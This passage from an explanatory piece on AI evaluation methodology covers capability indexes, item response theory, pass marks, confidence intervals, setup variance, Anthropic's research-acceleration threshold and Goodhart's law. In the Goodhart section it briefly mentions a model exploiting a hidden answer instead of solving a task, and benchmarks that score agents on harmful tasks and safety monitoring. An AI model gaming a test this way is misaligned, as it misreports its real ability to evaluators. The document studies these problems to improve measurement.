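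Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* offers a better basis for weights. It describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, and weights each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, for example, agentic knowledge work has a weight of 30% and business knowledge 25%. An outsider can check these frequencies, though a rare task may still matter most.

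### Estimating ability from difficulty

An average also needs every system to take the same tests, which is rarely the case over several years. *Item response theory*, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's results, comes from educational testing and does not have this limitation. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the usual formula for the chance that a system with ability θ passes a task:

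P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty* b is on the same scale as ability. The *discrimination* a sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that difficulty, and c is the chance of passing by guessing. For a task with b = 3, a = 2 and c = 0.1, a system with ability 2 has a 21% chance of passing, one with ability 3 has 55%, and one with ability 4 has 89%. To find the unknown values, a program starts with a rough guess at the abilities, such as the number of tasks each system passed. It estimates the tasks' parameters from that guess, uses them to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats both steps.

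If every system attempts every task, all tasks have the same discrimination, and no system can pass by guessing, ranking systems by estimated ability gives the same order as counting their passes. If discrimination varies but the other conditions hold, the order follows the sum of the discriminations of the tasks each system passed. This is again a weighted average, and it gives the most weight to the tasks that best separate strong systems from weak ones, whether or not those tasks are important. Discrimination also helps find faulty tasks. A negative value means that stronger systems fail the task more often than weaker ones, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

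The larger benefit comes when systems have taken different tests. Suppose model A scored 73% on test 1 and model B scored 27% on test 2. A third model took both and scored 50% on test 1 and 12% on test 2. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula without guessing gives test 1 a difficulty equal to the third model's ability and test 2 a difficulty two units higher. Model A's ability is one unit above test 1's difficulty, and model B's is one unit below test 2's, so the two models are equally able despite the 46-point difference in their scores.

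### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so a plain average was out of the question. Epoch AI now publishes a version of their method as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to its *Overview* uses 41 benchmarks. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

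score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

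The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between capabilities are meaningless on such a scale. GPT-5 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's scale but 35% higher on the one that Ho and colleagues used, where it scored 2.65 against 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

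Only differences between scores can be interpreted, and they need a reference point. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by 8 ECI points on average, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or four months of progress. "Four months behind" is easier to understand than 8 ECI points or 12 points on the Intelligence Index. When the ECI launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

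A gain of 10 points may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% on every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but give different distances between them. The ECI is therefore stronger evidence of which model is more capable than of whether progress has sped up. A model's estimate can also shift when Epoch AI adds new models or results, even if the model's own scores haven't changed. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the real gap is wider than 8 points.

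### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

Some work has no score at all, only a judge's preference between two results. An *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns such comparisons into a scale. The chance that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning ten times out of eleven. This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a variant that allows for how reliable the judges are. It also converts the results of pass-or-fail checks into artificial matches, so that they can enter the same rating.

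Ratings count only wins, so they avoid the problem of scores in different units, but they discard the size of each win. In the speed-up example, the all-rounder beats the specialist on two programs out of three, which puts it 120 points ahead. The 16-fold speed-up counts as just one defeat for the all-rounder. A small but consistent advantage can also produce a large lead. If judges prefer one system's reports ten times out of eleven because the headings are neater, that system leads by 400 points.

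A rating also depends on the opponents. It doesn't measure whether the work is usable, since the best of ten useless reports still wins its comparisons. A developer can raise a rating by entering many variants and publishing only the best. A single rating also can't represent circular results. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even chance in every match.

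### One number or a profile

The main evidence for using a single number is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of this agreement probably comes from comparing models of different generations, since a newer model usually beats an older one at almost everything. If so, a single number summarizes progress over several years well but is much less informative for comparing two models released in the same month.

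The variation in scores that a single number misses is partly systematic. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI removed general capability from the scores and found a remaining pattern associated with Anthropic's Claude models, which it called "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a customer who needs image analysis.

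The choice of weights affects which of two systems ranks higher only if each is better than the other on some component. A system that is at least as good on every component comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. The weights did matter when comparing the leading models in late October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index overall and came first on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, but GPT-6 Astra led both science tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0.

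A *profile*, which gives a separate score for each area, leaves the weighting to the reader. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka publishes one for each model in an online gallery. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall on the Intelligence Index, but Raschka (2026) lists 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so the overall score does not describe the model well in any of the four areas.

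These are still averages of test scores, so they change when the curator swaps in harder tests. Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question's demands on 18 scales, which cover kinds of reasoning and knowledge, among other things. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The ratings come from written descriptions of each level rather than from other systems' results, so adding a new model doesn't change existing scores, as it can with the ECI.

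Suppose two systems have the following abilities on two of these scales, and a job demands level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| System Y | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Demands of the job | 4 | 2 | – |

X and Y have equal averages, but only Y exceeds both demands, so it is the better choice for this job. X falls short in reasoning, and its extra knowledge is unlikely to make up for that. This comparison depends on the accuracy of the ratings, which Zhou and colleagues had a language model produce. A systematic error in how the model judges reasoning would affect the profile of every system they tested. Still, the ratings predicted success on individual questions about as well as other methods or better, and were more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, where a customer most needs a prediction.

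## Choosing a pass mark and showing that a system has cleared it

System Y suited its job because its abilities exceeded the levels the job demanded. Someone had to choose those levels, just as someone chose the coding agent's 60% pass mark in the opening example. Evaluators usually base a pass mark on convention, human results, the consequences of errors, or experts' judgement of the lowest acceptable performance. They then need enough runs to tell whether a system that passed is really above the mark or was lucky.

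### Asking experts for the minimum

Boards that license doctors and other professionals have long had to set pass marks. Many use the *Angoff method*, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each member of a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just fit to practise and estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. The sum of a member's estimates is the score they expect this candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel.

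Suppose three senior programmers set a pass mark for a test of five software repairs. They picture a junior colleague they would only just trust to work alone.

| Expert | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 | Fault 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.65 (73%) |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3.20 (64%) |
| C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4.15 (83%) |

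The experts' estimates average 73%. With so few experts, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so another panel might easily have chosen 68% or 79%. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates did. This brings the estimates closer together, but they may all still be wrong.

The method works less well for AI systems because the borderline candidate the experts imagine is a person. A programmer who can repair fault 5 can almost certainly repair fault 1. A system that repairs faults 2 to 5 but not fault 1 scores 80% and passes, although no expert on the panel had such a candidate in mind. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring a system to complete certain tasks, whatever its total score.

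### Working back from the cost of errors

If an evaluator knows what successes are worth and what failures cost, the pass mark follows from arithmetic. Suppose each success saves V dollars compared with having a person do the job, and each failure costs L dollars. A system with success rate p then gains pV − (1 − p)L per job on average, which is above zero when

p > L / (V + L).

The pass mark comes from the same break-even calculation as a confidence target. If a success saves $30 and a failure costs $270, the pass mark is 90%.

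Suppose that a person can check each result for $6 and redo the job if the result is wrong. If the checker catches every failure, the customer gains 30p − 6 dollars per job, and the pass mark falls to 20%. If the checker misses one failure in ten, the customer gains 30p − 6 − 0.1 × (1 − p) × 270 dollars per job, and the pass mark is 58%. A system that succeeds 70% of the time therefore passes with either checker but fails without one.

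Costs give the best-justified marks, but only for a known use, so they are little help to the developer of a general model.

### Convention: how a prediction became a pass mark

The 30% mark for the Turing test is probably the best-known pass mark in AI, and it began as a forecast. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described an *imitation game* in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Later readers treated the remaining 30% as the share of interrogators a machine has to fool.

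Nothing else justifies the 30% figure. If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person at all, they would mistake the machine for the person half the time. At 30%, they can still tell the difference fairly well.

In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped explain its poor English and gaps in knowledge, and 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human. That is 33%, but with so few judges the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 51%, so the result did not establish that the chatbot could fool more than 30% of such judges in general.

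Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used a different criterion in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They asked whether interrogators who spent five minutes talking to a person and a system at the same time could pick out the person more often than chance. Jones and Bergen instructed some of the systems to play a particular kind of person. The last two columns compare the results with each mark.

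| System | Chosen as the human | 30% mark | Chance (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | above | above |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | above | no clear difference |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | above | below |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | below | below |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | below | below |

GPT-4.5 without a persona meets the conventional pass mark but not the stricter one. With a persona, interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real people. That is a strong result about imitation in short conversations, but it would be odd to conclude that the model was more human than a person.

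A criterion of "no clear difference from chance" is flawed because it is easier to meet in a small study. If interrogators choose a system in 7 games out of 20 (35%), the 95% interval is roughly 14% to 56%. That interval includes 50%, so the system could "pass", but it would fail with the same rate over 1,000 games. The evaluator can avoid this by setting the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and requiring the whole interval to lie above 45%.

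### Which people, and what comparison

The Turing test compares a machine with whichever people happen to take part. On other tests, too, "human level" can mean very different scores depending on who is tested. David Rein and colleagues tried the science questions in *GPQA* (2023) on two groups. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. A model that scores 50% is well above the level of the second group but well below that of the experts.

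The time limit can matter as much as the choice of people. In 2024 METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems in a benchmark called RE-Bench. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had a budget of two hours per problem, but only half as high when the budget was 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, but anyone who claims that a system matches people still has to specify how long the people had.

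Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, proposes a comparison that makes these conditions explicit. He objects that the interrogator in a Turing test decides by subjective criteria, that the choice of questions may favour either side, and that a conversation can't test abilities such as moving around. In his *replacement test*, system S1 can replace system S2 if S1 succeeds in every case where S2 does. For every input t in the task,

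P(t, C[S2](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S1](t)).

C is the test context, the conditions under which both systems work, and C[S](t) is what system S does with input t in that context. P is the success criterion, and the arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true too. S2 may be a person. In a driving test, the input could be a starting position, a speed and a destination, the context would include the roads and signals, and P could require the driver to arrive without a collision. P should also cover response time where it matters, because otherwise the test can't distinguish a quick system from one that answers too late to be useful.

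This condition is much stricter than requiring a better average. Suppose a human driver handles 90 scenarios out of 100 and an automated car handles 98, but one of the car's two failures is in a scenario that the human handles. The car fails only a fifth as often, but it does not pass the replacement test. A regulator might well accept the car anyway, or might reject it if that failure meant hitting a pedestrian in plain view. How demanding the test is also depends on the system being replaced, and any system can replace one that always fails.

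Because the condition covers every possible input, testing can disprove it but never prove it. Sifakis also points out that cars that each drive safely may still cause traffic jams together, so he allows the test to compare a group of automated vehicles with a group of human drivers.

### Preferred work and acceptable work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 compare AI systems with professionals but define success differently. OpenAI's GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a person's work with an AI system's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the system's work or call it a tie. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its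 score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

At launch, GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, or 4 projects out of 240. Models have improved greatly since then, and OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The GPT-5 figures are old, but they show how much the same model's score can differ between the two measures.

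Some of that gap comes from differences between the projects. GDPval's tasks took a professional about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took about 29 hours and often required video, 3D models or other files that language models of the time handled badly. The rest may come from what the judges were asked. Judges can prefer the better of two reports when neither is fit to send, or prefer the person's report when both are. To separate these causes, the same judges would have to say which piece of work they prefer and whether each is acceptable.

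The treatment of ties also affects whether a system reaches "parity" with professionals, which people usually take to mean 50%. Suppose judges prefer the system's work in 40 comparisons and the professional's in 40, and call the other 20 ties. The two are equal, but counting ties as successes gives the system 60%. Under the same rule, a system with 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses would get 55% and pass, despite losing more often than it wins. If a tie counts as half a win, the first system scores 50% and the second 45%.

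### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and a system passes 85 runs out of 100, each on a different task. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. Here the square root is 3.6 points, so the interval is about 78% to 92%. A system with a true success rate of 79% could easily have produced this result. If the system instead passes 340 runs out of 400, the rate is again 85%, but the interval is about 81.5% to 88.5%. All of it lies above the mark, so the evaluator can reasonably report a pass.

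An evaluator should work out the number of runs before testing. To have about an 80% chance of showing that a system with true success rate p is above a mark m, the test needs roughly

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / (p − m)².

If the true rate is 85% and the mark is 80%, the formula gives 400 runs. With only 100 runs, a system with that true rate has about one chance in three of getting an interval entirely above the mark. If the true rate is 82%, the formula gives about 2,900 runs, because halving the gap between the true rate and the mark roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, which is too few to show reliably that a system this close to the mark has cleared it.

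The evaluator also needs to decide who has to prove what. A customer buying a repair agent will want the whole interval above the mark. For a dangerous ability, the developer should have to show that the whole interval is below it. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 20% of attempted cyberattacks, and a model succeeds in 15 of 100. The interval is about 8% to 22%, so the test has not ruled out a true success rate of 20% or higher.

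Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. If a developer tests ten versions of a system, all with a true success rate of exactly 80%, the chance that at least one gets an interval above the mark by luck is more than 20%. A fresh test of the chosen version would usually expose the lucky result.

### Ruling out rare failures

When a system never fails, the formula above is unusable because it gives an interval with no width. The evaluator can instead find the failure rate f at which a perfect record becomes very unlikely. With 300 independent runs, the chance of no failures is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when f is about 1%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the upper limit after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

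Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

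That is the most favourable case, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than 100 cars, so the first of these distances is within reach, but the software changes as the miles add up. Miles driven with an old version are evidence about the new one only if the update did not introduce new dangers.

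Testers can learn faster from less serious events. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if the ratio of deaths to injuries is similar for automated vehicles and human drivers. A car that avoids almost all minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would have a higher ratio.

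### Repeated tasks and paired results

These calculations assume that every run provides independent evidence. Suppose the 400 runs consisted of four attempts at each of 100 tasks. How much the later attempts add depends on the correlation ρ between runs at the same task. With m runs per task, the 400 runs are worth only

400 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. For m = 4 and ρ = 0.6, that is 143. The interval widens to about 79% to 91%, and the system no longer clears the mark of 80%. If repeated runs always agree, ρ is 1 and the evaluator is back to 100 runs and an interval of 78% to 92%.

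The same problem arises when several questions concern one passage of text or one piece of software. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple standard errors on popular benchmarks.

When an evaluator compares two systems, using the same tasks for both can make the result more precise. Suppose system A passes 340 tasks out of 400 and system B passes 320. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the 5-point difference has an interval from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so B might be just as good. The results on individual tasks contain more information:

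| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 310 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 50 |

The 360 tasks on which the systems agree do not help to separate them. On the other 40, A won 30 times and B won 10. The standard error of the difference is

√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/400) / 400,

or 1.6 points, and the interval is about 2 to 8 points. A is better than B on tasks of this kind. It still can't replace B in Sifakis's sense, because of the ten tasks on which only B succeeded.

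A human baseline adds uncertainty to the pass mark itself. If the 80% came from people who passed 80 of 100 other tasks, the system that passed 340 of 400 leads them by 5 points, with a margin of error of 8.6 points either way. The system clears a fixed mark of 80%, but these results don't establish that it is better than those people.

Few researchers who publish benchmarks do such calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. A gap of 40 points on 1,000 tasks needs no test, but readers can't trust small differences in the other 84% without calculating the uncertainty themselves. The reviewers also found problems that statistics can't fix, including vague definitions of the ability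 being tested.

### Uncertainty that more runs can't reduce

A confidence interval covers only chance variation under one test setup. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis of how much the setup changes results. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the setup. Popular testing libraries differ in their prompts and default *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

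For agents, scores depended most on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it works. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If a model scores within 10 points of a pass mark, the choice of scaffold may well determine whether it passes.

The company that runs the model can matter even more. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, and its score ranged from around 80% with some to below 40% with others. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or failed to pass on the right settings. These problems tended to be worst for new models, so the scores people quote in the week of a release may be the least reliable.

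Missing tasks cause a subtler problem. For technical reasons, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A system that passed 400 of those 477 would score 83.9% if the evaluator ignored the missing tasks and 80% if the evaluator counted them as failures.

An evaluator therefore has to fix the setup, including the scaffold and the provider, along with the pass mark.

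### A pass mark for the pace of AI research

Developers also use pass marks to decide when to take precautions, in which case passing is a sign of greater risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets such a threshold for the automation of AI research. The company reaches it if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

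Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

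Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes its main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its researchers. They attributed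 perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't prove whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, just as 85 passes out of 100 don't prove whether a system's true pass rate is above 80%. For an early warning, it makes more sense to ask the developer to show that it has not crossed the threshold, and these data could not do that.

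The interval also doesn't account for disagreements about how to interpret the scores. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an objection from Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-failure model of time horizons. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump. Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR also tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

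The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with the original, 10 points may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, so a ratio between two rates is uncertain. The ratio also depends on which models are included. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 after newer models were added, including some that Anthropic had not released.

The baseline is another source of doubt, because Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI made a significant contribution. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year on average, and by 12 a year over the fastest three generations, then rise by 20 this year. This year's rate is twice the average but only 1.67 times the fastest rate, so the threshold has not been crossed.

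In August 2026, a public report by Anthropic described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97 (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading her colleagues' later assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

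On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the policy also counts expected acceleration.

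A good reason to count expectations is that a benchmark score reflects research the developer has already finished, so a company that waits for scores to prove a doubling will take precautions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

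In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then changed the threshold before its August report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), so the verdicts in the two reports are not directly comparable. If the policy also specified the index, the baseline period and which end of the confidence interval has to cross 2, reviewers with access to the data could at least agree on what would count as crossing the threshold.

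## Testing whether the index rewards the wrong behaviour

A developer has a reason to keep its model's score down if passing a threshold would require more safeguards, and a reason to push the score up if it is selling the model. In either case, it may find a way to change the score without changing the system's abilities. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975, when he wrote that statistical patterns used in monetary policy tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Evaluators can't remove these incentives, but before publishing an index they can look for the easiest ways to raise it.

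### Four ways that scores and abilities come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy, such as a test score, weakens its link with the goal.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses good luck | The best of ten systems usually does worse on a fresh test |
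| Extremal | A link that held for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | Near the top of a coding benchmark, most remaining failures come from faulty tests |
| Causal | Someone raises the score without raising the ability | A developer trains a model on the test's own questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the rule | A model finds a hidden answer instead of solving the task |

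The regressional kind is unavoidable because every score contains some error. If errors and abilities both follow normal distributions, and errors cause half of the variance in scores, a system that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Choosing the highest scorer is still the right decision, but its ability will tend to be lower than its score.

Whether the effect gets worse than that depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only this mild effect. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme abilities, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower ability.

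A loophole can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 systems have true success rates spread evenly from 20% to 80%, and ten of them happen to find a loophole that scores 100%. Those ten take the top ten places with an average true success rate of only about 50%, while the next ten have true rates close to 80%.

### Score a policy that does nothing useful

The easiest check is to score a program with no skill. It might do nothing, give the same answer every time, or guess every answer, which plain accuracy rewards.

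Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tried this on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

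F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Two real models that behave very differently can also have almost the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of them, calling almost everything unsafe, yet its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, separates the two models, with 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The constant program scores 0.5.

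The constant program's F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe records. It would be 0.95 if 90% were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. Its balanced accuracy stays at 0.5 whatever the proportion, so using balanced accuracy instead of F1 fixes the problem.

But balanced accuracy creates an incentive to accept many more false alarms for a few more catches, because it gives the two error rates equal weight even when unsafe records are rare. If a monitor reads 10,000 records, 100 of them unsafe, and classifies 90% of each kind correctly, its balanced accuracy is 0.90, yet 990 of its 1,080 alarms are false. A developer could raise the score by catching a further 2% of the unsafe records while wrongly flagging a further 1.5% of the harmless ones, which would mean two more catches and about 150 more false alarms.

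An agent that does nothing can also outscore a real one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench, the test of customer service agents. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some customers in the test ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an empty response to them as a success. On the retail tasks, the agent that returned empty responses scored only 6%.

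An index of reliability would have made the empty agent look even better compared with real agents. Its pass^8 is also 38%, because it does the same thing every time, whereas a real agent's score tends to fall as the number of required successes rises.

One remedy is to rescale scores so that the trivial agent gets 0 and a perfect agent gets 100%. The GPT-4o agent then scores (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −5%. This makes it clear that the agent did worse than the trivial one, but it doesn't show which agents understood the rules. Requiring a written refusal would help somewhat, but it would also reward an agent that refuses every request. A better design pairs each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always complies then scores zero, though the designer has to write twice as many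 tasks.

Safety tests for agents especially need this check. AgentHarm, another benchmark in Wang and colleagues' study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Their safety score is 1 minus that share, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, at 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. The study does not show how much of that safety score was due to incompetence. Comparing results on harmless versions of the same tasks would help, because an incompetent agent should fail those too.

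### Ask what the index leaves out

Testing the index with a trivial policy exposes only crude faults. To find subtler ones, an evaluator can list what matters to the user, cross out whatever the index records, and ask how a developer could raise the score by sacrificing what is left.

For years, California required companies that tested automated vehicles on public roads with a safety driver to report *disengagements*, in which the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. These figures don't show that Baidu was ahead, because with only six events, the 95% interval for its figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, and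 Waymo's figure is well inside that range.

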